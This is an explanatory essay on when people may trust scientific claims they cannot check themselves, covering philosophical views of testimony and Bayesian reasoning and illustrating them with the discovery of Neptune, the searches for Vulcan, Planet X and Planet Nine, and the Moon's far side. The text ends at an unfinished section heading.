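# Trusting scientific claims you cannot check: testimony, the division of epistemic labour and testable consequences

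## What it means to know something on another person's word

The epistemology of testimony is the philosophical study of when people are justified in believing what others tell them. Few people have dated a rock or isolated a virus, and the rest hold their beliefs about geology and disease because somebody told them. The American philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these but not for all of them, since much of it is open only to people with long training, and "intellect is too small and life too short".

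Most philosophers now use *testimony* broadly, to mean any spoken or written statement that someone else comes to believe because a speaker or writer made it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) gives a newspaper report, a doctor's diagnosis and a stranger's directions as examples. Some philosophers have wanted a narrower definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady required the statement to be evidence for what it asserts, the speaker to be competent, and the audience to need evidence on some unresolved question. Critics answered that a man who insists that people burst into flames all the time has still testified, even if his word is worthless. Jennifer Lackey proposed separating what a speaker means to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes the speaker to convey. The hearer's side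 matters more for scientific claims, because a climatologist can learn from a ship's logbook even if the captain never imagined such a reader.

*Epistemic dependence* is having good reason to believe something only because someone else has the evidence for it. Hardwig depends on his mechanic in this way. A *direct check* means observing the claimed thing or event oneself or, for a mathematical claim, working through the proof. Hardwig would have to take the carburettor apart and know what to look for, which he cannot do. But he can drive the car after the repair, and if the diagnosis is right, the stalling should stop. The end of the stalling would be an *empirical consequence* of the diagnosis, something observable that should happen if a claim is true, given certain other assumptions. One such assumption is that the mechanic did the rebuild properly. Philosophers call this an *auxiliary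 assumption*, a further claim needed to derive an observable prediction. If the prediction fails, the auxiliary assumption may be what is false.

### Two meanings of the division of labour

The driver and the mechanic are taking part in the *division of epistemic labour*, in which each person investigates a little and relies on others for the rest. Sanford Goldberg concluded from this in *Relying on Others* (2010) that how good a hearer's belief is depends partly on how well other people did their share of the work, and not only on what goes on in the hearer's own head.

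His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, compares two versions of one conversation. Fred, whom Wilma has long known to be reliable, tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he has made it up, which he has never done before. Barney really was there, but only by luck did Fred's invented story match the truth. Wilma listens equally carefully in both versions and notices nothing wrong. Yet it seems that she knows where Barney was only when Fred knew it too. Since her own thinking was the same each time, the difference must lie with Fred.

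David Barnett's case of two traffic reports is a problem for this view. Rebecca, who is reliable, tells a driver that one road is jammed. Umar, who is unreliable, says that another is clear. The driver has no reason to trust one more than the other, so it would be strange to call the driver justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. But the objection is much weaker if a belief can be justified without being knowledge. The driver can then be equally reasonable in believing both reports and still gain knowledge only from Rebecca's. A reader of scientific papers is in the same position, and may be blameless in believing a result that its author made up.

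The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher used a nearly identical phrase, "the division of cognitive labour", to discuss how a scientific community should divide its researchers among rival approaches to a problem. Hardwig and Goldberg instead ask what one person may believe on the basis of another's work.

### Hardwig's formula and the quarrel about evidence

Hardwig described two people, A, who has evidence for a proposition *p*, and B, who has none. B, like a layperson, has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig concluded that this gives B good reasons to believe *p* too, even if B has never carried out the inquiry, lacks the talent ever to do so, cannot judge A's evidence and does not even understand it. He placed himself in B's position on relativity, having tried and failed to master first-year calculus.

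His main argument is that calling B's belief irrational because B lacks the evidence has an absurd consequence. People in any complex culture together know far more than one person could find out alone, so they would become less rational as their shared knowledge grew. B could avoid depending on a particular expert by studying the subject, but a person who tried this with every subject would end up with crude and untested opinions about nearly everything. B can also ask a third person, C, whether A is any good, which is often wise but leaves B dependent on C.

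Few philosophers object to the argument so far. Hardwig's controversial claim is that B's good reasons are not evidence for *p*. By evidence he meant anything that counts toward establishing the truth of *p*, and he held that what B has found out counts only toward establishing that A knows what he is talking about. He gave two arguments for this. First, the case for *p* is no stronger after B hears about A's evidence. Second, a chain of people trusting one another is worthless unless it ends in someone who has the evidence. In a footnote he added that when two experts, A and C, have conflicting evidence, only A's evidence counts against C's, and B's trust in A adds nothing.

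Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replied that B's good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe *p* is itself evidence for *p*. He also saw a problem within Hardwig's position, and Moretti develops this problem in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. Hardwig stressed that scientists depend on other scientists just as laypeople do, and his example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. If so, A has often taken *p* from a colleague. If testimony is never evidence, then in such cases A has no evidence for *p* either, and B is wrong to suppose that A has some. The formula was meant to explain why trusting experts is rational, but in very many ordinary cases it would depend on a false assumption.

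Moretti's main argument uses probability. He treats a fact as evidence for a claim, for a given person, if learning the fact should raise that person's degree of belief in the claim. Let E be the fact that the expert has asserted P, let K be the proposition that the expert has evidence strong enough to support belief in P, and let Pr(P | E) stand for the probability of P given E. Three things hold in ordinary cases:

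- Pr(K | E) > Pr(K). An expert's assertion makes it more likely that the expert has strong evidence.
- Pr(P | K) > Pr(P). The existence of strong evidence makes P more likely.
- Pr(P | E and K) ≥ Pr(P | K), and Pr(P | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(P | not-K). Once the layperson knows whether the expert has strong evidence, hearing the assertion does not make P less likely.

A theorem due to Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche then gives Pr(P | E) > Pr(P), so the expert's word is evidence for P. The last condition is included because support does not always pass along a chain. Being a penguin makes an animal more likely to be a bird, and being a bird makes it more likely to fly, but being a penguin does not make it more likely to fly. Moretti limits his claim to mathematics and the natural sciences because, in economics, a famous forecaster who predicts a fall in share prices may help to cause one.

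Moretti offers a reply on Hardwig's behalf. Evidence may belong to a community as a whole, in which case A's measurements are already part of the community's evidence, and B adds nothing to it by hearing about them. Moretti grants the point but thinks it does little to help Hardwig, because a court that calls an expert's testimony evidence is not referring to the evidence a community holds as a whole.

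The objection seems right for anyone deciding what to believe, because an expert's word raises the probability of what the expert asserts. Hardwig's version is still a useful warning against counting a thousand people who trust A as a thousand measurements. He also noted that most of his paper would hold even if he were wrong on this point, since B's reasons depend on A's on either view.

### Reductionism and non-reductionism

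Hardwig's formula assumes that B has good reasons to trust A, but philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether B needs any. *Reductionism* is the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a report reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves come from testimony. It is usually traced to David Hume, who wrote in *Of Miracles* (1748) that all trust in witnesses comes from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". In his view, our only ground for believing a report is our experience that reports usually match the facts. *Non-reductionism* is the view that a hearer may believe a report unless there is reason to doubt it. It is usually traced to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, whom O'Brien discusses alongside Hume in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony*. Reid thought that nature had given people matching dispositions to speak the truth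 and to believe what others say. In his view, lying takes effort while telling the truth does not, and children believe everything they are told until someone deceives them.

Reductionists disagree about what the hearer's reasons should show. *Global reductionists* ask for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Coady thought hearers could not get such reasons without circularity. To find out whether Alice tells the truth, a hearer asks Bill, and to find out about Bill, the hearer asks Carly. Eventually the person vouching for Carly is Alice, Bill or another stranger. Hume faced the same objection in 1762, when George Campbell asked how he, or anyone, could know what people had observed "in all ages and countries" except by testimony. Only mankind as a whole could have observed much of what Hume based on "our experience", though the phrase sounds like the experience of one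 careful person.

A related objection is that nobody has the time or equipment to establish for themselves that testimony is generally reliable. They would have to confirm a good sample of what people report about history, medicine, biology and other subjects. Elizabeth Fricker added that the sample would prove little, because "testimony in general" is not one kind of thing. People are reliable about their own taste in music, for example, but often unreliable about politics.

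*Local reductionists*, including Fricker, therefore ask only for reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. Someone whose friend has several times announced a new puppy, and who has visited each time and seen it, has such reasons without asking anyone else. Fricker describes an ordinary adult as "absolutely awash with relevant circumstantial evidence" about whether a speaker deserves trust. *Evidence of Evidence and Testimonial Reductionism* (2012) similarly answers the objection that hearers have too little evidence by arguing that they typically have their own evidence about what evidence the speaker has. For example, if someone phones from a window overlooking the street, the listener can work out without being told that the caller can presumably see whether it is raining.

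But small children have hardly any experience of this kind, and it would be odd to say that a three-year-old is unjustified in believing her mother. Similarly, a visitor to a foreign city who asks a passer-by for the hotel seems justified in walking where he points, despite knowing nothing about him. Tim Kenyon replies that the setting is informative even when the speaker is a stranger. Other critics cite psychological studies suggesting that people are poor at telling when a speaker is wrong or lying. If justified belief depended on this skill, people would have far fewer justified beliefs than anyone supposes, though other researchers interpret the experiments more favourably.

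Fricker answered the problem of children by allowing people to simply trust others while they are still learning how the world works. Afterwards, they must keep watch on each speaker. This is already a *hybrid view*. O'Brien reports Axel Gelfert's objection that the learning never ends. A new student of any field has to take on trust both its results and its standards for judging them, and no earlier experience supplies those standards. The objection is serious for scientific claims because, on a subject like particle physics, most adults are permanently in the position Fricker reserved for children.

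Non-reductionists can explain how children and travellers learn from what others tell them, but their view seems to permit gullibility. If a report needs no support, a reader may believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing about the blog looks suspicious. In Lackey's example, someone watches visitors from another planet drop a notebook containing a report, apparently in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder does not know whether these creatures keep diaries or write fiction, and so has no reason either to doubt the report or to believe it. Believing it anyway looks irrational. Some non-reductionists, such as Goldberg and David Henderson, reply that the hearer must also watch for grounds for doubt. This requirement rules out some careless belief in blogs, but it helps less with the notebook, since the finder would not know what to look for.

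On Lackey's hybrid view, the speaker must actually be reliable, and the hearer must have some reasons of her own, but they need only be good enough to make trust not irrational. Critics suspect that such hybrids face either the old objections or new ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as open. Philosophers also disagree about how to apply the labels. O'Brien argues that Hume was not a reductionist about ordinary testimony, since he accepted most history by default and demanded supporting evidence for miracles because they are a special case.

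Hardwig's formula falls between the two positions. It requires B to have good reasons, as reductionism does, but lets B get them by asking C, which strict reductionism forbids. This seems realistic for science. Some of a layperson's reasons come from her own observation, since anyone can watch an eclipse arrive at the minute the almanac gives. Most of the rest, such as who holds which post and which journal is respectable, come from other people. If no testimony were allowed at any point, almost nobody would be justified in believing in viruses.

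### How far a report should move a belief

None of these views settles how strongly to believe a report, but some arithmetic helps. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before a source reports that it is true. The source says "true" for 95% of true claims of this kind and 5% of false ones. The report is therefore 19 times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false (95 divided by 5). This number is called the *likelihood ratio*.

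Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest in terms of odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 19 gives odds of 19 to 9, or a probability of 19 out of 28, about 68%. After one report from a very good source, the improbable claim is now probable, but there is still almost a one-in-three chance that it is false.

Now a second source with the same record also says "true". If the two are *independent sources*, meaning that their errors do not share a cause, the odds go up by 19 again, to 361 to 9, or about 98%. If the second source merely copied the first, it would have said "true" after the first report whether the claim was true or false. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 68%. Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 4,000 claims of this kind, 400 are true:

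| Claims still standing | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| After one source says "true" | 380 | 180 | 68% |
| After a second, independent source says "true" | 361 | 9 | 98% |
| After a copy of the first report instead | 380 | 180 | 68% |

The 5% rate of calling false claims true matters more than it may appear to. A source that says "true" for 95% of true claims and also for half of the false ones has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, so its report would raise the probability of a claim from 10% to about 17%. The starting probability matters just as much. If only one claim in a thousand of this kind is true, a report from the source with the 5% rate raises the probability to about 2%. Hume recognised this when he wrote that testimony to an event loses force the more unusual the event is, although he subtracted the weaker evidence from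 the stronger, whereas Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

People often copy others' opinions selectively. Alvin Goldman argued that people who merely follow one another's opinions should not count separately, but David Coady has answered that this principle does not hold in general. It can fail, for example, if a colleague passes on every true report she hears but catches half of the false ones and keeps quiet about them. Even though she has observed nothing herself, her repeating a report doubles the odds that it is true, raising the probability from 68% to about 81%, because she would have been half as likely to repeat it if it were false.

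Working separately is not enough either. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who bring different perspectives, and values both. Two chemists who never speak but use the same faulty thermometer design are independent only in the first sense, and their agreement could come from the thermometer.

In these terms, reductionists think the hearer needs grounds, apart from further testimony, for believing that the likelihood ratio is well above 1. Non-reductionists think the hearer may assume it is until something suggests otherwise.

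### Testing a claim through its consequences

The same arithmetic applies to observations, so a claim that nobody can check directly need not rest on reports alone. But a prediction tests a theory only together with auxiliary assumptions, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). One of his examples was the old theory that light consists of particles. Combined with Newton's assumptions about how matter attracts those particles, it implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that something in the combined set of assumptions had to be wrong, but the experiment alone could not show which. A determined physicist could have kept the particles and changed the account of how water acts on them. Hardwig would face the same problem if his car stalled again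 on the way home from the garage, since the diagnosis may have been wrong or the mechanic may have botched the repair. A failed prediction therefore counts heavily against a theory only when there is separate reason to trust the auxiliary assumptions, and a successful one counts heavily in its favour only when the same result would have been unlikely if the theory were false.

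## Neptune: a planet most people have never seen

Neptune is the eighth planet from the Sun and orbits about 30 times as far out as the Earth. It is too faint to see with the naked eye, so nearly everyone who believes in it relies on testimony. A few astronomers believed in it before anyone had knowingly seen it, because Uranus, the seventh planet, was not where their calculations put it. A prediction had failed, and they had to decide which of their assumptions was false, a problem Duhem later described.

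### The errors in the tables of Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier astronomers had recorded it 17 times and taken it for a star, so there were records of its position going back to 1690. In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of where Uranus should be, which he calculated from Newton's law of gravitation, including the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. He could fit an orbit to the old observations or to the new ones, but not to both, and he decided that the old ones were inaccurate.

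Uranus soon departed from the new tables as well. The error almost disappeared around 1830, but by the 1840s it was larger than ever (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). It was still only 50 to 100 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), at most about a twentieth of the Moon's apparent width, but astronomers could measure positions much more precisely than that.

Bouvard's predictions depended on Newton's law and on several auxiliary assumptions, including that the old records were accurate, that space was empty and that no unknown body was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers considered giving up each of these. Blaming the old records did not help once the new ones disagreed with the tables too. A comet might have hit Uranus around 1781, but a single impact could not explain errors that kept changing. Some astronomers suggested that a thin medium was slowing Uranus down, and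 others that it had a massive moon, but neither idea fitted more than a century of positions. The remaining explanations were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that another planet was pulling on Uranus.

The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel tried changing Newton's law of gravity. As Krajnović recounts in *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021), Bessel supposed in 1823 that Saturn might attract different bodies with different strengths. To fit the data, Saturn's mass had to be 1/2482 of the Sun's when it acted on the Sun and 1/2428 when it acted on Uranus. These figures differ by only about 2%, but the second conflicted with the mass astronomers needed to explain Saturn's effect on Jupiter, and Bessel dropped the idea. He also experimented with pendulums of gold, lead, marble and other materials to see whether gravity acted on them all equally. He eventually became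 convinced that Newton's law held and that an outer planet was disturbing Uranus.

Urbain Le Verrier, the French mathematician who predicted where Neptune would be, did not work on alternatives to Newton's law of gravity. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes him as saying the law should be changed only as a last resort, after every other explanation had failed. His reason was that people had blamed the law for unexplained motions before, and closer study had always proved them wrong. This was a fair inference from experience, but it did not guarantee that the law would hold in the next case.

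### From the errors to a position

Astronomers usually start with a planet's mass and orbit and calculate how it disturbs its neighbours. Le Verrier and, separately, John Couch Adams in Cambridge had to work backwards from the disturbance of Uranus to the planet causing it. They did not know the disturbance exactly, because nobody knew what orbit Uranus would follow if nothing disturbed it. Krajnović counts seven unknowns: the new planet's mass, its orbital period, the date when Uranus overtook it, and four numbers describing the undisturbed orbit of Uranus.

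Both men made the problem manageable by guessing the planet's distance from the Sun. They used the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the distances of the known planets that Newton's theory did not imply. In astronomical units (AU), where the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, the rule gives a planet's distance as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n being 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. For Uranus, n is 6 and the rule gives 19.6 AU, close to the true 19.2. It put the next planet at 38.8 AU. Le Verrier also assumed that the planet moved in the plane of the Earth's orbit, as the known planets nearly do. He later let the distance vary and settled on 36.15 AU, adding that it had to lie between 35.04 and 37.90.

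In June 1846 Le Verrier predicted that the planet would be at a longitude of about 325° at the start of 1847, though he thought he might be wrong by 10°. Longitude here means direction from the Sun, measured around the plane of the Earth's orbit. On 31 August he revised the figure to 326°32′ and added that the planet should show a disc about 3.3 arcseconds wide.

Adams had published nothing, but he had privately given a similar longitude to George Airy, the Astronomer Royal. Airy was sceptical until he saw Le Verrier's figure. A biographical article, *John Couch Adams* (2020), stresses that the two men reached essentially the same conclusion independently, with somewhat different data and methods. Their agreement was good evidence about the planet's direction but much weaker evidence about its distance, because both had started from the same assumption, the Titius–Bode rule, and both ended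 up with orbits that were much too large.

Airy persuaded James Challis, who ran the Cambridge Observatory, to search for the planet. Challis began on 29 July, and on 4 and 12 August he recorded Neptune without recognising it. When he compared his lists for those two nights, he was satisfied after 39 stars that his method worked, and he stopped before reaching Neptune, which was number 49.

### The night of 23 September 1846

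Le Verrier had trouble getting anyone to look. On 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory who had once sent him a dissertation. Galle received the letter on 23 September and observed that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They first looked for a disc, without success. D'Arrest then suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart by Carl Bremiker, which the Berlin academy had printed but not yet distributed. Galle read out the positions of the stars he saw and d'Arrest looked for each one on the chart, until they came to a star that was missing from it. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would.

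Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune's longitude was wrong by about 1°. According to Laskar, Le Verrier compared it with the observed longitude and found a difference of 52 arcminutes (60 arcminutes make a degree). A later recalculation, which Krajnović cites in his 2021 chapter, gives 1°03′.

A planet at a random point around the Sun would lie within 1° of a given longitude one time in 180. Le Verrier first estimated that his calculation could be wrong by up to 10° in either direction. If all errors in that range were equally likely, a sound calculation would come within 1° one time in ten. The match was therefore 18 times as probable if the calculation was sound as it was if the calculation had no connection to the planet's position. Given that likelihood ratio, someone who had given the calculation even odds should have moved to odds of 18 to 1, or about 95%.

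This arithmetic assumes a single prediction, fixed in advance. Adams made several, and they varied by about 20°. If that range is extended by 1° at each end, a planet would fall within it by chance about once in 16 times. If Le Verrier had also kept changing his prediction, Galle's discovery would have been much weaker evidence for his method.

### A wrong orbit and a nearly right position

Later observations showed that both men had got the orbit badly wrong. The masses below come from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019), and the other figures come from Krajnović. Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, which has an eccentricity of zero.

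| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Years per orbit | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Neptune's real distance from the Sun was well outside the limits Le Verrier had declared. The American astronomer Sears Cook Walker established this by finding Neptune in French star records from 8 and 10 May 1795. The observer had marked the position as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have moved. With positions spanning half a century instead of a few weeks, Walker could calculate the orbit properly. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, then announced that Neptune was not the planet astronomers had predicted and that Galle had found it by "a happy accident". Peirce later worked out Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon Triton, and accepted that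 Neptune accounted for Uranus's departures from its predicted path.

The discovery involved some luck, but less than Peirce supposed. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in 1822. Until then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forward, and afterwards it was behind and pulled Uranus back. The date of this change shows the direction in which the two planets lined up, even if the distance between them is uncertain. Neptune's mass and distance are harder to work out separately, because a heavy planet far away can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a lighter one nearby. Le Verrier and Adams put Neptune too far out and compensated by making it too heavy.

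The eccentricity also compensated for the distance. On Le Verrier's figures, his planet was closest to the Sun in about 1826, at 32 AU, and was then moving around the Sun at 2.07° a year, compared with Neptune's 2.18°. His orbit was much too large on average, but it was nearly right for the decades when Neptune had disturbed Uranus most. As Krajnović recounts, André Danjon showed in 1946 that both predicted orbits had to approach the real one during these years to fit the data. If astronomers had waited until 1900 to look, Neptune would have been more than 25° from the position Le Verrier's figures gave.

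A successful prediction does not confirm every assumption behind it. Galle's discovery was strong evidence for an unseen planet and for Newton's law, but not for the Titius–Bode rule, which was wrong for Neptune by more than 8 AU.

### Vulcan and Planet X

Le Verrier next applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point where Mercury's elliptical orbit comes closest to the Sun gradually moves around the Sun, by 43 arcseconds per century more than the pulls of the known planets can explain. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. An amateur astronomer named Lescarbault announced that year that he had seen the planet, and the press called it Vulcan, but it never appeared again. The proposal was reasonable. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a planet of about three Earth masses, orbiting the Sun about every three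 days, would have produced the extra movement, and astronomers now know of many such planets around other stars.

But Vulcan did not exist, and the faulty assumption was Newton's law. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy without any new planet. According to the theory, the closest point of a planet's orbit advances on every circuit by an angle, in radians, of

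6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Einstein could not have adjusted anything in the formula to make it fit, since astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in it.

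Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the paths that Newton's law implied, and each time Le Verrier kept the law and proposed an unseen body. This was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury, but astronomers could not tell this from the discrepancies alone. The further evidence they needed came when Galle found a planet where Le Verrier said it would be, whereas nobody could find Vulcan and a rival theory accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. The failed searches for Vulcan were not decisive by themselves, because a belt of bodies too small to see would have had the same effect on Mercury.

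The American astronomer Percival Lowell made a different mistake. Small discrepancies seemed to remain in the motion of Uranus after astronomers had allowed for Neptune, and Lowell inferred a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses. He died in 1916 without finding it. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, continuing the search at Lowell's observatory, found a moving object in roughly the expected part of the sky. Astronomers at first took the object, now called Pluto, for Planet X.

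But Pluto was about six times fainter than expected and looked like a point, although a planet the size of Neptune would have shown a disc. Estimates of its mass fell for decades, and the discovery of its moon Charon in 1978 allowed the first accurate measurement. Pluto has only roughly 0.002 of the Earth's mass, about 3,200 times less than Planet X needed to explain the discrepancies. As Batygin and colleagues explain, the discrepancies disappeared after the Voyager 2 spacecraft flew past Neptune and astronomers corrected Neptune's mass by 0.5%. They had come from that small error, so no planet was missing and Newton's law was accurate enough here.

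Pluto was near the predicted position by coincidence. Such coincidences are less surprising when astronomers make many predictions. Between 1909 and 1932, Lowell's rival W. H. Pickering predicted seven different planets, with masses from 0.045 to 20,000 times the Earth's. Neptune's disc and mass distinguished it from Pluto, and astronomers could measure both without relying on the original prediction.

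### Planet Nine and the Rubin Observatory

A similar argument about a planet beyond Neptune is still undecided. Thousands of icy bodies, called trans-Neptunian objects, orbit beyond Neptune. Batygin and colleagues argue that the most distant of them, with average distances above about 250 AU, have orbits that point in similar directions and share a similar tilt. Some never come close enough to Neptune for its gravity to explain their orbits, and others have steeply tilted or backward orbits. They propose that the cause is "Planet Nine", with 5 to 10 times the Earth's mass and an average distance of 400 to 800 AU. Le Verrier could tell Galle where to point a telescope, but these ranges leave observers a large part of the sky to search.

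The main objection is that the clustering may come from where astronomers have looked. Objects on very long orbits are bright enough to see only when they are near the Sun, and many surveys avoided the crowded star fields of the Milky Way. If surveys covered only some directions well, they would tend to find objects whose orbits point in those directions. So few objects are known that each new one could noticeably change the statistics (Space Daily, *Konstantin Batygin said in June 2026*, 2026).

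Astronomers have also proposed other causes. In 2004 Michael Brown, who later co-proposed Planet Nine, and his colleagues thought that stars near the young Sun were the more plausible explanation for the orbit of Sedna, one of the detached objects. In November 2026 a team led by Patryk Sofia Lykawka proposed a smaller "Planet X2", of 1.5 to 2 Earth masses. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Evidence of Earth-Like Planet Hiding Beyond Neptune* that Jonti Horner, a member of the team, said that both planets might exist, or only one, or neither. If planets of such different masses are both still possible, the known orbits are not yet strong evidence for either.

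The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began its main survey on 30 June 2026, can test the clustering more fairly. It photographs the southern sky repeatedly with one camera and records where it pointed. Astronomers can therefore add simulated objects to that record, calculate how many the telescope would have found, and correct for those it would have missed. If the clustering disappears from this larger sample, Planet Nine will lose much of its support.

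Holman, Jurić and colleagues (2026), in *2026 ED138*, report that a search of Rubin's early data turned up 2,440 previously unknown trans-Neptunian objects. The intrinsically brightest of them, 2026 ED138, is between about 610 and 1,530 kilometres across, depending on how much light its surface reflects, and may be a dwarf planet. Earlier surveys missed it because it lies far south and close to the Milky Way's crowded star fields. This supports the critics' premise that older surveys were patchy, but it does not show that the clustering is an illusion. The object's average distance is 43 AU, which is much too close for it to belong to the group on which the case for Planet Nine depends.

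The team checked the discovery much as Walker had checked Neptune's orbit. They calculated where 2026 ED138 should have been in past years and looked for it in archived images from another telescope in Chile. In the first batch of matches, the earliest was 1.8 arcseconds from the calculated position, although the uncertainty there was 66 arcseconds. They later traced the object back to February 2016. Outsiders can attempt this kind of check too, because Rubin publishes alerts about what it detects. *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data* (2026), a paper by a single author, uses the public alerts to look for Rubin's new objects in the same archive.

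Professional and amateur astronomers watching the alerts also noticed R631, which goes round the Sun backwards on a path tilted by 142°. Whitt (2026), in *Backward world?*, gives its orbital period as about 548 years, which implies an average distance of roughly 67 AU. Backward orbits are among the things Planet Nine is supposed to explain, but one object cannot show how common they are. Cooper reported on 30 November 2026, in *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet*, that nobody had yet found Planet Nine. If Rubin does not see it soon, the planet could be in a part of its orbit where it is faint or where coverage is poor, so ruling out every possible orbit would take longer than testing the clustering.

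### What a person with no training can check

Neptune itself is much easier to check. Anyone with a small telescope or good binoculars can look up its position for tonight, find the faint dot and sketch the stars around it. When Neptune is opposite the Sun in the sky, it moves about 1.7 arcminutes a night against the stars, or about a third of the Moon's apparent width in a week. Watching for this shift repeats the essential part of what Galle and d'Arrest did, with much less risk of repeating Challis's mistake, because the observer knows from the tables which dot to watch.

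A more patient observer can estimate Neptune's distance from the Sun. As the Earth goes round the Sun, Neptune appears to swing about 1.9° to either side of its average path, as a nearby tree shifts against distant hills when a walker moves sideways. A swing of that size means Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The observer still has to trust others for Neptune's mass, its composition and the history of its discovery, which depends on letters and notebooks from the 1840s. Someone without a telescope can reason that thousands of amateurs use the published positions and would notice if Neptune were not there.

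Checking an eclipse forecast takes less equipment. The next total solar eclipse, on 2 August 2027, will cross southern Spain and North Africa, and anyone in its path can check the predicted times with a clock. But a correct forecast is weaker evidence for the theory of gravity than it seems, because ancient astronomers could predict many eclipses from their records alone, since similar ones recur after about 18 years and 11 days. Modern forecasts give the time to within seconds for a particular town, which is much harder to do from a repeating pattern. Someone who checks one learns that the forecasters can calculate where the Moon's shadow will fall, but still trusts their explanation of why it falls there.

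An occultation, in which one body passes in front of another, is a sharper test. When the Moon covers a star, the star disappears almost instantly, at a time that depends on the observer's location. Asteroids also cover stars, and amateurs spread across the predicted track can each time how long the star vanishes. Their combined timings give the asteroid's outline. Each amateur has directly checked one line across the asteroid and relies on the others for the rest, and on professional catalogues for the star's exact position.

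Amateurs can also receive radio signals from spacecraft. Dishes a few metres across are enough for some craft near Mars, and in 2024 volunteers using the 25-metre Dwingeloo radio telescope in the Netherlands picked up Voyager 1, which is far beyond Neptune. They can check that the signal comes from the predicted direction and that its frequency shifts by the predicted amount as the Earth's rotation moves the dish towards or away from the source. A transmitter on the ground would not behave like this. But the volunteers get these predictions from the space agency's data, and detecting a faint signal is much easier than decoding it. Someone who has picked up a Voyager signal must still take NASA's word that Voyager 2 took the close-up photographs of Neptune in 1989.

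## The far side of the Moon, the Sun's core and light beyond the cosmic horizon

A small telescope is enough to see Neptune, but some claims are much harder to check directly. Before 1959 nobody had seen the far side of the Moon, although a spacecraft might one day reach it. Nobody will ever visit the Sun's core, but particles from it reach the Earth. Light that has crossed the cosmic horizon can never come back, and no information about it can reach us either.

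### Mountains nobody had seen

The Moon turns on its axis once per orbit, so one side always faces away from the Earth. The far side became a standard example for the logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s who took science as the model for all knowledge. A. J. Ayer, who introduced their ideas to English readers, used it in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) to explain the *verification principle*. In the passage reprinted in *Ayer's Verificationism*, he says that a sentence makes a factual claim for a person if and only if that person knows what observations would lead him to accept it as true or reject it as false.

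In 1936, Ayer counted "there are mountains on the farther side of the moon" as meaningful because it was verifiable in principle. No rocket could yet take him there to check, but he knew what he would look for if he got there. He contrasted this claim with the philosopher F. H. Bradley's remark that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could not conceive of any observation that would count for or against Bradley's remark, and concluded that it had no literal meaning.

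The principle is about meaning, so it doesn't settle how probable the mountains were. Astronomers had fairly good evidence for them. The Moon wobbles slightly as seen from the Earth, so about 59% of its surface can be seen over time, and the visible strips of the far side were as rugged as the near side. No law of physics implied that the hidden part had mountains, but it would have been surprising if they had ended where the visible part did.

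In October 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed about 70% of the far side and sent the pictures back by radio. They were blurred, but most of the ground looked like rugged highland. Soviet scientists named one long bright feature the Soviet Mountains, but better pictures later showed that it was a streak of material thrown out by an impact. The far side does have many mountains elsewhere, and the crew of Apollo 8 saw that side directly in 1968. The bigger surprise was that dark lava plains, which cover about 31% of the near side, cover only about 2% of the far side. Someone who assumed in 1958 that the two sides were alike would have correctly expected mountains but greatly overestimated the extent of the plains.

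### Why the verification principle failed

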